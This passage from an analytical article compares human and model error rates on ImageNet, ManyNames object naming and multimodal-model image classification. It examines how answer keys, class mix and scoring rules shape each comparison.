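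They prepared much more thoroughly than the 2014 annotators. They practised on validation images that would not be in the test, including exercises with immediate feedback on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They wrote a labelling guide with detailed entries for 431 classes, and a dog show judge helped with the hardest breeds. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per class, compared with 13 for the earlier annotators. Each person labelled the same 2,000 photographs, 1,000 old and 1,000 new in shuffled order, over 28 days. The median time per photograph was 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes.

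Here are the results as error rates under multi-label scoring, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Person or model | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8% (13.6–18.2) | 24.3% (21.3–26.8) |
| AdvProp | 6.4% (5.0–8.1) | 11.7% (9.4–13.5) |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 4.5% (3.3–6.0) | 10.4% (8.2–12.1) |
| Person A | 8.1% (6.5–10.0) | 8.9% (6.8–10.4) |
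| Person B | 5.3% (4.0–6.9) | 6.1% (4.4–7.4) |
| Person C | 3.8% (2.7–5.1) | 3.3% (1.9–4.1) |
| Person D | 4.3% (3.1–5.7) | 5.2% (3.6–6.3) |
| Person E | 2.7% (1.8–4.0) | 3.5% (2.1–4.4) |

On the old photographs, the best model is in the middle of the human range, ahead of A and B and behind C, D and E. The abstract describes the latest models as "on par with our best human labeler". The body of the paper is slightly more favourable to people, because a test that compares FixRes and E photograph by photograph gives a p-value of 0.037 in E's favour. I don't put much weight on that figure, because E is the best of five people and the test doesn't account for that selection. On the 2015 claim, Shankar and colleagues found that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the models of that time.

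The new photographs separate people from models much more clearly. No person's error rate rose by more than one percentage point, while the error rates of the two best models each rose by more than five. With only 1,000 photographs of each kind, any one person's true increase could be a point or two larger than measured. But all five people's measured changes are close to zero, and even person A, the weakest, did better than FixRes on the new set.

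It is less certain why people kept their accuracy. Shankar and colleagues suspected that models have an advantage when tested on the same kind of images they trained on, since people are less attuned to one particular collection. The work on selection frequency also suggests that the new photographs, though harder for a hired worker scanning a grid of 48, may not be harder for someone with a guide, examples and as much time as they want. Everyone in this experiment was trained, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary people would do equally well on both sets.

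The labellers also helped to write the answer key used to judge them, which may have favoured them. A, B and C had reviewed the photographs before the test, and all five labellers reviewed the human answers afterwards, since the first key covered only the models' guesses. To limit the bias, A, B and C stayed away from the images for six months before the test, D and E had never seen them, and the final review mixed human and model answers without showing the labellers which were their own. D and E both did better than the best model, which is reassuring. But all five had used the same guide to the boundaries between classes, and the reviewers relied on the same understanding to decide what was correct, so some of the human advantage may come from that agreement.

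People and models also mislabeled different photographs. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 were of objects, including a cup and a nail. In the 590 classes that are not animals, the five people mislabeled 0.9% to 3.0% of the old photographs and 0.2% to 3.3% of the new ones, while FixRes mislabeled 5.0% and 10.9%.

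### Whether the loss on new images persists

The models in that comparison date from 2020 or earlier. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, repeated the comparison of old and new photographs with 315 models. Under single-label scoring, every model still did worse on the new set, by roughly 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point. They conclude that the drop largely results from single-label scoring.

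That seems too strong. Their multi-label keys for the two sets came from different annotation efforts, and the key for the new photographs has more than one label for about 48% of them, against about 16% for the old photographs. Anzaku and colleagues themselves report that when Shankar and colleagues marked samples of both sets by one method, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%. A longer list of accepted answers lowers the error rate on the new photographs even if the models are no better at recognizing objects. With one method for both sets, Shankar and colleagues still measured a loss of 5 to 8 points. Missing labels probably explain part of the loss, and some of the later models probably lose much less than the models of 2020 did.

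The question is open for the models of 2025 and 2026. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, but on relabelled photographs from the original ImageNet. ImageNetV2 has been public since 2019, so recent models may have been trained on its images.

### A second look at the best models' mistakes

The multi-label key contained only answers that 72 models and five people had given, so if a later model was the first to name something in the picture, its correct answer would count as an error.

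Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, measured how often that happened. ViT-3B, a model with three billion parameters, made 676 apparent errors on the 20,000 old photographs with multi-label annotations. A panel of five reviewed them all and discussed any disagreements. Some cases took research. In one, the model had called a yellow car a taxi, though nothing but its colour marked it as one. The panel confirmed that it was a taxi by recognising a bridge in the background, working out which city it was, and finding pictures of that city's taxis with the same car model and number plates.

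After the review, 298 of the 676 apparent errors (44%) turned out to be correct answers, unclear answers or cases with a faulty label. The model's error rate fell from 3.7% to 2.1%. For another leading model, Greedy Soups, the panel reviewed 198 answers that ViT-3B had not given and judged 92 to be correct or to have problematic labels.

The panel called a remaining error major if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Confusing two similar breeds of large white dog was minor. By this standard, 41% of ViT-3B's remaining errors and 36% of Greedy Soups' were major. The error rate doesn't separate major errors from minor ones, so a model with a rate near 2% can still make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

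This kind of review mostly lowers the models' error rates. The panel examined photographs that a model had got wrong according to the key, and Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never looked at photographs where every model agreed with a faulty label. A thorough check of the answers marked correct would probably have added some errors. Vasudevan and colleagues did not review Person E's mistakes anew either. They rescored E's old answers with the corrected key, which changed E's error rate only from 2.7% to 2.6%.

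On the 1,000 old photographs that E had labelled, the comparison now came out like this:

| Error rate | All classes | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| ViT-3B | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Greedy Soups | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

So by 2022 both models had passed the best labeller overall, but neither had done so on objects.

### How the mix of classes decides who is ahead

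The "all classes" column depends on how many photographs show objects. ImageNet has 590 object classes and 410 classes of animals and other organisms, with equal weight for each class, so objects make up 59% of the test. Let w be the share of objects in some other test with the same kinds of photographs. The expected error rates, in percent, are then

- person E: 4.6 − 3.6w
- ViT-3B: 2.6 − 0.7w
- Greedy Soups: 1.6 − 0.4w.

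The person's rate falls fastest as w grows because E is much better at objects (99.0% right) than at organisms (95.4%), while the models are about equally good at both.

| Share of objects | Person E | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 59% (ImageNet) | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 69% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 94% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
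| 100% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

(The formula gives E 2.5% at ImageNet's own mix, a tenth of a point less than the published figure.)

E and ViT-3B score equally when 69% of the photographs show objects. E does better when the share is higher, and the model does better when it is lower. ImageNet's share is 59%, ten points lower, so replacing about 100 animal classes with object classes would have reversed the result. E matches Greedy Soups only when the share reaches 94%.

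The crossing points are rough, and the second is very rough. On about 590 object photographs, E made six errors (1%) and Greedy Soups made seven (1.2%). If E had made one more, it would have had no lead over Greedy Soups at any mix of animals and objects. Greedy Soups was clearly better than E on animals and indistinguishable from E on objects, and 1,000 photographs are too few to establish more than that.

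The same calculation shows progress in a way that doesn't depend on ImageNet's mix of objects and organisms. In the 2020 results, FixRes erred on about 3.8% of organisms and 5.0% of objects, while E, the best labeller, erred on about 5% and 1.2%. Their overall error rates would be equal if roughly one quarter of the images were objects, and E would be ahead at any higher share. The best labeller was therefore ahead in about three quarters of the range of possible mixes in 2020. By 2022 that had shrunk to about a third against ViT-3B and almost nothing against Greedy Soups. Some of that shift comes from the corrected labels, and it applies only to the old photographs. On the new ones, E had a lower error rate than FixRes on both objects and organisms, so E would have been ahead with any mix.

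### What could justify 590 and 410

An evaluator who defends the overall figure needs a reason for weighting the classes this way. How often people see these things in daily life is a poor justification. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, so a class-balanced test shows one dog for every five objects, from cups to suspension bridges. Few people see dogs in that proportion, and hardly anyone needs to name the breed each time.

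Weighting by the size of the vocabulary, with each class counting once, also involves a choice, because the result depends on how finely the list divides things up. Splitting "dog" into 118 breeds gives dogs 118 times the weight they would have had as a single class, and the builders could just as well have split chairs. The boundary between organisms and objects is a choice too. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, count 410 organisms, 522 artifacts and 68 classes that are neither, and the figure of 590 objects combines the last two groups.

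A practical use does determine how much weight animals and objects should get. A wildlife identification app has to identify almost no objects, and by these figures both 2022 models would beat E at that task. A system that catalogues household goods has to identify almost no animals, and E would have beaten ViT-3B at that task and roughly matched Greedy Soups. Both comparisons are meaningful, but neither measures "object recognition" in general.

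One argument for looking at objects alone is that their labels are better. Shankar and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird photographs are labeled with the wrong species, and they regard ambiguity as a smaller concern for objects. That is a good reason to trust the object figures more, but using them alone to decide whether people or machines are ahead leaves out the part of the test where people do worst.

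The mix of classes doesn't matter much when comparing two models. Greedy Soups has a lower error rate than ViT-3B on both objects and organisms, so it does better at any mix of the two, and an arbitrary but fixed set of classes served researchers well for such comparisons. The mix matters when comparing people with machines because their strengths differ. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting dogs, other animals and objects separately, which lets readers apply the weights of their own task. Within each group, the error rate is still an average that gives every class equal weight, so a cup counts as much as a yawl.

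## People and a model naming objects freely

On ImageNet, people and models chose from the same 1,000 classes. Without such a list, people often choose different names for the same object. ManyNames, a collection of names that people gave to objects in photographs, has real examples like the duck on the pond. For one photograph of a duck, 27 people answered "bird" and 8 answered "duck". For another, 33 answered "duck" and 3 answered "bird". *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming* (Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2020) turned such answers into an answer key and used it to compare people with a model.

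### Why an object has several right names

Some names for an object are synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane". Others differ in how general they are, so the same pet can be called an animal, a dog or a Rottweiler. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues described three levels of generality, called the middle one the basic level, and found that people usually prefer it. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) summarises the usual explanation, which is that basic-level names carry a lot of information and clearly separate one kind of thing from another.

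The preferred everyday name is not always at the basic level. Pierre Jolicoeur and his colleagues found in 1984 that people tend to use a more specific name for an unusual member of a category, so they call a sparrow a "bird" but a penguin a "penguin". Psychologists call the level of the preferred name the entry level. Tanaka and Taylor found in 1991 that experts also favour more specific names in their own field, like the birdwatchers in the earlier example who wrote "mallard".

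The choice of name also depends on the picture. In the Cognitive Science Society's *What makes a duck a duck?*, Eleonora Gualdoni discusses two ManyNames ducks like those above. She suggests that people may have preferred "duck" for one of them partly because ducklings were following it, a typical scene for ducks.

Many alternative names for an object are not more or less general versions of each other. A woman on holiday is also a tourist, and a cake is also a dessert. *Object Naming in Language and Vision* (Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda, 2020) compared people's answers with each object's existing label. For 58% of the answers that differed from the label, the WordNet database gave no link such as synonym, broader term or narrower term. Some of those answers were mistakes, but an evaluator still can't build a complete answer key by looking up synonyms and broader terms.

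### Measuring how far people agree

Name agreement is the extent to which different people give a picture the same name. Most studies report it as the percentage of people who gave the most common name, according to *Cultural Influences on Name Agreement*. In French norms it cites, everyone gave the same name for a shark, but only 21% gave the most common name for an anteater.

The percentage leaves out how the other answers are spread, so psychologists also use an entropy measure that Snodgrass and Vanderwart introduced in 1980:

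H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave name i. H is zero when everyone gives the same name and 1 when two names are equally common. If half of the people give one name and the rest split evenly among five others, H is about 2.2, although the most common name still has 50%.

If we leave out the one person who said "chicken", "bird" has a share of 27/35, or 0.77, for the first duck, and "duck" has 0.23. H is then 0.77 × 0.37 + 0.23 × 2.13, or about 0.78. For the second duck, H is 0.41.

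When people often give different names to the same object, scoring them against a single label gives them high error rates. *Timed picture naming norms for 800 photographs of 200 objects in English* reports an average name agreement of 66% for its photographs and 85% for an earlier set of line drawings. If a researcher accepted only the most common name for each picture, the people who supplied the names would have error rates of 34% on the photographs and 15% on the drawings.

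Few of those "errors" would be failures to recognise the object. *Distinct Effects of Lexical and Semantic Competition during Picture Naming* scored separately whether people gave the most common name and whether they identified the right kind of thing. Someone who says "coat" where most say "jacket" fails only the first test, while someone who calls a piece of chalk a "straw" fails both. Of 384 pictures, 16.4% had low agreement on the name, but only about 2% had low agreement on what the object was.

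### From 36 names to an answer key

The objects in ManyNames come from Visual Genome, an earlier collection of labelled photographs, and belong to seven groups, including people, clothing, food and vehicles. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda put a red box around one object in each photograph and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the first name that came to mind. In the first round, nine workers saw each photograph and could also report an unclear box or a hidden object. The researchers used these reports to discard about 5,500 photographs. Three more rounds brought the total to about 36 names for each of 25,000 objects.

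People gave an average of 5.7 different names per object, or 2.9 after the researchers dropped names that only one person had given. Many of these names were for the wrong thing. A box around a jacket also contains part of the person wearing it, and some workers named the person. Others called a bear a "ball" because there was a ball beside it.

Silberer and colleagues therefore ran a second round on 19,427 of the photographs. They skipped objects that everyone had given the same name, which they assumed to be reliable, and names that only one person had given, which they assumed to be unreliable. Three workers checked the names for each photograph and made two judgements:

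- **Adequacy.** Each worker rated the name as perfectly adequate (1), slightly inadequate (0.5) or totally inadequate (0), and the researchers took the average.
- **Same object.** Each worker decided whether the people who gave this name and the people who gave the most frequent name probably meant the same object.

A name entered the key if at least one of the three workers thought it referred to the same object as the most frequent name, and if its average adequacy was above 0.4. The second threshold is lenient, since a name passes even if all three workers find it slightly inadequate. It also passes if one finds it perfect, one slightly inadequate and one totally inadequate, but fails if one finds it perfect and the other two totally inadequate. Silberer and colleagues wanted to remove clear errors but keep unusual, acceptable names, and they advise other researchers to choose different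 thresholds for different purposes.

The same-object rule removed about 14,300 of the 15,900 names that failed. In one photograph, the box surrounds a table with food on it. Twenty-three people said "table" and six said "food". The workers judged "food" perfectly adequate for what was in the box, but it counts as an error because it names a different object from the majority's choice. The remaining key averaged 2.2 names per object.

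### How the key changes the distance

The model was Bottom-Up, a widely used system from 2018 that finds and names objects in photographs. Its developers had trained it to give each object one name from a list of 1,600. Silberer and colleagues kept the 1,253 names that also occurred in ManyNames, and tested the model on 1,145 photographs whose most frequent name was among them. So the people named objects freely, but the model chose from a fairly long list that always included at least one right answer.

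Silberer and colleagues calculated the human error rate by scoring every name the original workers had given for these photographs, so the rate describes an average worker giving one answer. A majority vote would have had an error rate of zero, because the most frequent name is always in the key.

The model got 61.2% of the objects right against the original Visual Genome label, 73.4% against the most frequent name and 87.9% against all valid names. People scored 91.1% against all valid names, an error rate of 8.9%. If a reader compares all three model results with that one human figure, the model's distance from human level shrinks from 30 points to 3 without any change in the model. But the human figure belongs only to the last key. People do much worse on the other two:

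| Answer key | Model's error rate | Human error rate, same key | Difference | Difference from 8.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single label | 38.8% | about 37% | about 2 points | 29.9 points |
| Most frequent name | 26.6% | 24.1% | 2.5 points | 17.7 points |
| All valid names | 12.1% | 8.9% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

The 37% is an estimate based on Silberer and colleagues' finding that the original label accounted for 63% of people's answers on average. That finding covers the full collection, not just the 1,145 test photographs, and leaves out names that only one person gave. The estimate is probably close, because the most frequent name's share is nearly the same in the test photographs as in the full collection.

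When people and the model are scored with the same answer key, the model is only two or three points behind. Nearly all of the apparent 30-point gap comes from scoring the model with a strict key and people with a generous one. The model makes 1.1 times as many errors as people when only the most frequent name counts as correct, and about 1.4 times as many when all valid names do. The ratio is higher with the generous key because that key removes disagreements over wording, so real mistakes make up more of the remaining errors.

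Even the remaining gap is not very precise. With 1,145 photographs, the 95% interval for the model's 12.1% error rate is about 10.2% to 14.0%. People's 8.9% is below that range, so they were probably better than this model on photographs of this kind, but their lead could be as small as about one percentage point.

### Where the model falls behind

The overall difference of 3.2 points is an average over seven groups of objects, and the model's results vary greatly between them. These are the error rates when all valid names count:

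| Group | Photographs | People | Bottom-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 224 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Clothing | 97 | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| Food | 98 | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| Buildings | 50 | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| Vehicles | 182 | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Household objects | 279 | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Animals and plants | 215 | 2.7% | 3.7% |

The model does about as well as people on photographs of persons. On photographs of clothing, it names 76.3% correctly, while people name 91.7% correctly. Clothing and food make up 17% of the test but about two thirds of the total gap between the model and people. If all seven groups had equal weight, the gap would be 4.8 points instead of 3.2.

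About 14 of the model's 23 errors on clothing named the wearer, based on the percentages that Silberer and colleagues give. For example, the model answered "man" when shown a box around a suit. People sometimes make this mistake too, but much less often. The model may therefore recognise clothes better than its score suggests, but have trouble telling which object the box marks. Naming the person is correct when the box marks a person, so this tendency may partly explain both the model's good result on persons and its poor result on clothing.

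The model and people also tended to choose different names for persons, which the result for this group doesn't show. The model gave the most frequent name for 70.1% of the persons, while people gave it 59.6% of the time. People more often used other valid names, which might describe someone's age, job or activity. If the key had included only the most frequent name, the model would have scored more than ten points higher than people on this group because its answers were more conventional.

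### A key made from the answers it marks

The human error rate has a more serious problem, because the people being scored also supplied the answer key. When a model gives a name that nobody in ManyNames gave, Silberer and colleagues call it "unobserved" and count it as wrong. A human answer can never be unobserved, because the observed names are all the names people gave.

| Why an answer counts as wrong | People | Bottom-Up |
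|---|---|---|
| It names another object | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| It is an inadequate name for the right object | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Only one person gave this name | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Nobody gave this name | impossible | 7.1% |

The last row contains 81 answers, more than half of the model's errors. If 37 of them, or 45%, were valid names that none of 36 people used, the model would have matched the human error rate. The share could be that high. The panel that reviewed ViT-3B's apparent errors on ImageNet found that 44% of them were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label.

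But it is probably too high here. Nine of the 12 unobserved answers on clothing named a person, and on food the model made mistakes such as "board" for a cake. Silberer and colleagues call their treatment of unobserved names a simplifying assumption. A few people could check all 81 answers in an afternoon, which would answer most of the question.

The third row shows a bias in the other direction. Names that only one person gave count as wrong without any check, which adds 3.9 points to people's error rate and only one point to the model's. Some of these names look valid, such as "dessert" for a cake and "desk" for a table. If half of all such names were valid, the gap would grow to about 4.7 points, and 65% of the model's unobserved answers would have to be valid to close it.

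People's own answers also help determine which answers the key counts as correct. For one photograph of a cake, two people said "bread", and the judges accepted it. If either of them had not taken part, only one person would have said "bread", and that answer would have counted as wrong.

A fair test would therefore take the human error rate from people whose answers did not go into the key. The evaluator would collect new names from them and from the model, mix the names missing from the key, and have judges rate them without knowing which came from people and which from the model. Evaluators with many models to test often use a language model or a measure of similarity in meaning instead of human judges. The human error rate could rise, because new people would sometimes give names that nobody had given before, or fall, because they would get credit for rare names that were right.

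The new group would need a description, as any human baseline does. In *Picture perfect*, four groups of people named the same 225 objects. Two groups saw photographs and two saw clip art, and the most frequent name sometimes differed between groups. Agreement with the most frequent name overall was 83% among people in a laboratory and 86% among Mechanical Turk workers. These differences are small, but the gap between Bottom-Up and people is also small.

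Researchers can also avoid the circularity by marking answers with their own rule. *Psycholinguistic norms for the dominant and secondary names*, a study of Mandarin speakers, accepted any name for the pictured thing or a part of it, as well as broader terms. It classed 14.2% of the responses as wrong or missing. But the researchers first removed 20 of the 720 pictures because more than 30 of the 40 participants failed to recognise them. Removing them is sensible when choosing pictures for experiments, but the error rate would be too low as a human baseline because it excludes the pictures people found hardest.

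### Other languages

An answer key made from English names can't simply be translated for use in another language. He, Liao and colleagues (2023) collected about 20 Mandarin names for each of 1,319 ManyNames photographs (*The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation*). For one photograph, 16 people had called the animal a "bear" in English and 6 had called it a "polar bear". In Mandarin, 8 people gave the word for "polar bear" and 7 the word for "bear". If the key for each language held only the most frequent name, a model that answered "bear" in English and translated it correctly into Mandarin would be marked wrong in Mandarin.

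Agreement also varied between groups of objects in Mandarin. Names for animals and plants again varied least, with an average H of 1.2, and names for buildings varied most, at 2.3. In English, names for people had varied most. The Mandarin values are higher overall than the English ones, but this doesn't show that Mandarin speakers agree less, because the researchers deliberately chose more photographs with varied names.

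Naming data is hard to compare across more languages because researchers have organised it in different ways. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (Kučerová and List, 2025) links 17 datasets in 30 languages to a shared set of concepts. These links could help an evaluator check whether a model is similarly far from people in each language, but each language would still need its own answer key and human baseline.

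### Newer systems

Bottom-Up is far behind current systems, so we can infer little about them from its 3.2-point gap. Later studies have mostly tested whether models name things as people do, which an error rate does not measure. A model that always called the first duck a "bird" would make no errors, even though 8 of the 36 people called it a "duck".

Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, gave three vision-language models the same instruction as the ManyNames workers. They drew repeated answers from each model, kept ten per object, and compared the mix of names with people's. LLaVA 1.5 did best, scoring about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no names in common) to 1 (identical proportions). The human mix comes from many people with different habits, so it is a demanding standard for a single model, and Testoni and colleagues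 doubt that one model could reproduce it.

Sawyer and colleagues tested whether newer models prefer basic-level names. They asked Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo for minimal descriptions of 28,250 photographs, and found the expected basic-level word in 60% of Llama's answers and 52% of Molmo's. The remaining answers include both wrong names and correct names that were more specific or more general, so their shares are not error rates. The researchers conclude that the models share the human preference, but they did not ask people to describe the same photographs. When they told the models to answer as experts, the rates fell to 54% and 49%, which they interpret as the effect seen in human experts. But the models also had to introduce themselves as experts within a limit of 30 tokens (word pieces), so some answers may have been cut off before naming the object.

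An error rate makes no sense for some pictures. In *SceneGram*, Junker and Zarrieß (2025) asked people what they saw in tangrams, abstract figures made of a few geometric pieces. Of ten people who saw one figure beside plain colours, four said "crab", two said "bowl", and the others said "dog", "seal", "letter c" and "space ship". The larger of two LLaVA models said "house" seven times and "boat" three times. Nobody can say that "house" is wrong if "space ship" is right, but Junker and Zarrieß could still show that the models' answers were less varied than people's.

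Newly learned names have no established usage that could serve as an answer key. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, a picture of an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked how far they agreed that the name could apply to both. Thirty people answered the same question, giving 2,400 judgements on 800 pairs of pictures. Both people and models were less willing to extend a name after a change of shape than after a change of texture, but the models accepted names for altered objects when people rejected them. Evaluators could miss this tendency with a test like ManyNames, in which a model gives one name per object and isn't asked which other names it would accept.

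## Multimodal models naming images without a list of classes

Bottom-Up used a list of 1,600 names, but a multimodal large language model, which takes pictures and text as input and replies in text, can name images without a list. It may label a photograph of a pug "pug", "dog" or "a small dog asleep on a sofa". Most image collections record one name per photograph, so the evaluator needs a rule for matching replies to labels, and this rule can change the error rate at least as much as the choice of model does.

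### Four ways to mark "dog" for a pug

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal models by asking "What type of object is in this image?" about photographs from ten collections. Some collections show everyday objects and places, others show textures, actions or satellite views, and the hardest are labeled by kind of flower, dish, pet, car or aircraft. The researchers scored every reply in four ways.

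Text inclusion scores a reply 1 if it contains the recorded label and 0 if it doesn't. The reply "dog" therefore scores 0 for an image labeled "pug", as does "sofa" for one labeled "couch". The reply "trash can" scores 1 for an image labeled "can".

In the second measure, Llama inclusion, a small language model (Llama 3.2) is given the reply and the label, but not the photograph, and decides whether the two match. Conti and colleagues describe "dog" for a pug as correct but generic, so that reply should count as a match and score 1.

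The third measure, semantic similarity, uses a program called Sentence-BERT, which turns texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with related meanings. The score, from 0 to 1, is the similarity between the list for the model's answer and the list for the correct label. "Dog" gets partial credit because it is close in meaning to "pug". If the model replies "The object in this image is a dog", the extra words change the list and can lower the score, even though the answer is the same.

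Concept similarity corrects for this by splitting the reply into parts, scoring each one, and keeping the highest score. A reply of just "dog" has only one part, so its score stays the same.

Only the first two measures give an error rate directly, because a similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the answers are wrong. Conti and colleagues therefore combine two of the measures. They use Llama to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a concept similarity of 0.6, a threshold they call arbitrary, to separate specific answers from generic ones. For a photo of a pug, the answer "dog" should count as right but score below 0.6.

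### Where the measures disagree

The measures often rank the models differently. Here are two pairs of models from the results, with all scores out of 100:

| Photographs | Model | Text inclusion | Llama's verdict | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and places | InternVL2 8B | 40.6 | 74.4 | 48.2 | 74.0 |
| Everyday objects and places | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 30.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
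| Cars and aircraft | Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 62.3 |
| Cars and aircraft | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

On everyday objects and places, InternVL2 is ahead by every measure except semantic similarity, which gives short replies higher scores. On cars and aircraft, LLaVA-OneVision ranks first of all 13 models when Llama judges the replies, but last on concept similarity. The same replies have an error rate of 100% by text inclusion and 23% as judged by Llama.

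The labels explain most of this. A car's label gives the make, model and year, so a model that answers "car" never includes the label but may satisfy a lenient judge. When Llama judges the answers, LLaVA-OneVision even scores higher than SigLIP, an image-matching model that got 69.2% right by choosing from the list of correct labels, but this doesn't show that LLaVA-OneVision is better at identifying cars.

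Llama is also inconsistent. It accepted "food" for a Caesar salad but rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone. The similarity scores can rank a wrong answer above a right one. For a caprese salad, "creamy sauce" got a higher concept similarity than "food".

That weakness also appears in a large sample of names. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) drew 100,000 pairs of names from taxonomies, which are trees of broader and narrower categories, and checked whether names that are close in the tree also get high similarity scores. For species names, the rank correlation between Sentence-BERT's scores and one measure of closeness was 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. When the second name was always a true but broader name for the first, the correlation was only 0.25. So a threshold on similarity is a poor way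 to tell "dog" from "pug", at least for plants and animals.

Some of the apparent errors correctly describe something else in the picture. Conti and colleagues used a tagging model to list the contents of each photograph, and 30% to 60% of the replies they had classed as wrong and generic matched one of the tags. The tags may be wrong, but the matches suggest that single-label scoring inflates these error rates, as it did on ImageNet.

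The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Conti and colleagues added "Be specific", all the models got worse. When they asked about a flower, car, pet or other category instead of an object, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", an average of 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. The models could already produce some of these specific names, but the original question didn't make clear that a breed or species was wanted.

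### From a free reply to one of 1,000 classes

An evaluator can avoid judging free-form replies by matching each one to a class from a fixed list. Kisel and colleagues did this with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and compared three formats.

For open naming, the model had to give the most specific label that fit the main object, and the prompt included examples of the detail wanted. A text encoder of the same kind as Sentence-BERT then found the class name whose representation was closest to that of the reply. This always produces a class, even when the reply is vague, so "dog" may be matched to the wrong breed.

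A model's score therefore depends on the encoder used to grade it. GPT-4o's open answers were graded 63.9% correct with one encoder and 70.9% correct with another that averaged each class name's embedding over several stock phrases. Qwen3-VL's accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% across encoders. Kisel and colleagues report each model's result with the encoder that gave it the highest accuracy.

In the second format, the model chooses from four options, one of which is the recorded label. The difficulty depends on the other three, known as distractors. The researchers picked them at random, by similarity of name, or from the classes that a strong image classifier most often confuses with the right one. In the third format, the model sees all 1,000 class names and must copy one. The error rates below are for the same 625 photographs, one per class, scored against the original labels:

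| Model | Four options, random | Four options, similar names | Four options, often confused | All 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 4.1% | 9.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.7% | 6.9% | 14.2% | 35.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 16.3% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.7% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 57.4% |

All four models' scores are almost perfect when the distractors are random, and too close together to rank the models. With the full list, GPT-4o gets a quarter of the photographs wrong and LLaVA-OneVision more than half.

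The 0.4% error rate is also misleading because a model can choose the recorded label even when it is wrong. Annotators who later checked these photographs rejected the recorded label for 88 of the 625. GPT-4o missed only two or three photographs, so it must have chosen the recorded label for nearly all of those 88. If a photograph shows a goblet and the options are "espresso", "tractor", "zebra" and "pier", a model can pick "espresso" by elimination. This takes some knowledge of the world, but the model doesn't need to be able to name what is in the picture.

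Even when given the full list of class names, models don't always copy a name from it. GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of the photographs and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier evaluators counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead mapped them to the nearest class name, as in open naming. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% and GPT-4o's from 75.4% to 76.4%. Many of the mapped answers were shortened class names, and giving credit for those seems fair. But about 6% of GPT-4o's answers outside the list were versions of "I don't know", which the mapping also turns into a class.

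Smaller details of the format can matter just as much. The researchers sent GPT-4o ten photographs per request. When all ten came from the same class, its score against the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the model tended to give the whole batch the same label. When they asked LLaVA-OneVision for a class number instead of a name, its score fell from 42.6% to 7.7%.

Giving models the list of acceptable class names raised some scores and lowered others. GPT-4o scored 76.4% with the list and 70.9% without it, and InternVL3.5 also did better with it. Qwen3-VL scored two points higher without the list, and LLaVA-OneVision nine points higher. Earlier work had found that every model did worse without the list, which Kisel and colleagues attribute to scoring by text inclusion.

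### Why new labels help some models more than others

Kisel and colleagues also relabelled the 31,250 validation photographs of 625 classes, and accepted any valid label. They left out most wildlife, which is hard for non-experts to identify, but kept the dog breeds. The table gives error rates under the old and new labels. For each multimodal model, it uses the better result from open naming or the full list. The last column covers 1,894 photographs whose old label the annotators replaced with a single different one.

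| Model | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where they replace the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 38.0% | 29.4% | 63.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 35.7% | 27.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.3% | 23.3% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 17.6% | 61.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 15.9% | 12.9% | 66.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 11.8% | 11.1% | 72.8% |
| EVA-02 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 73.2% |

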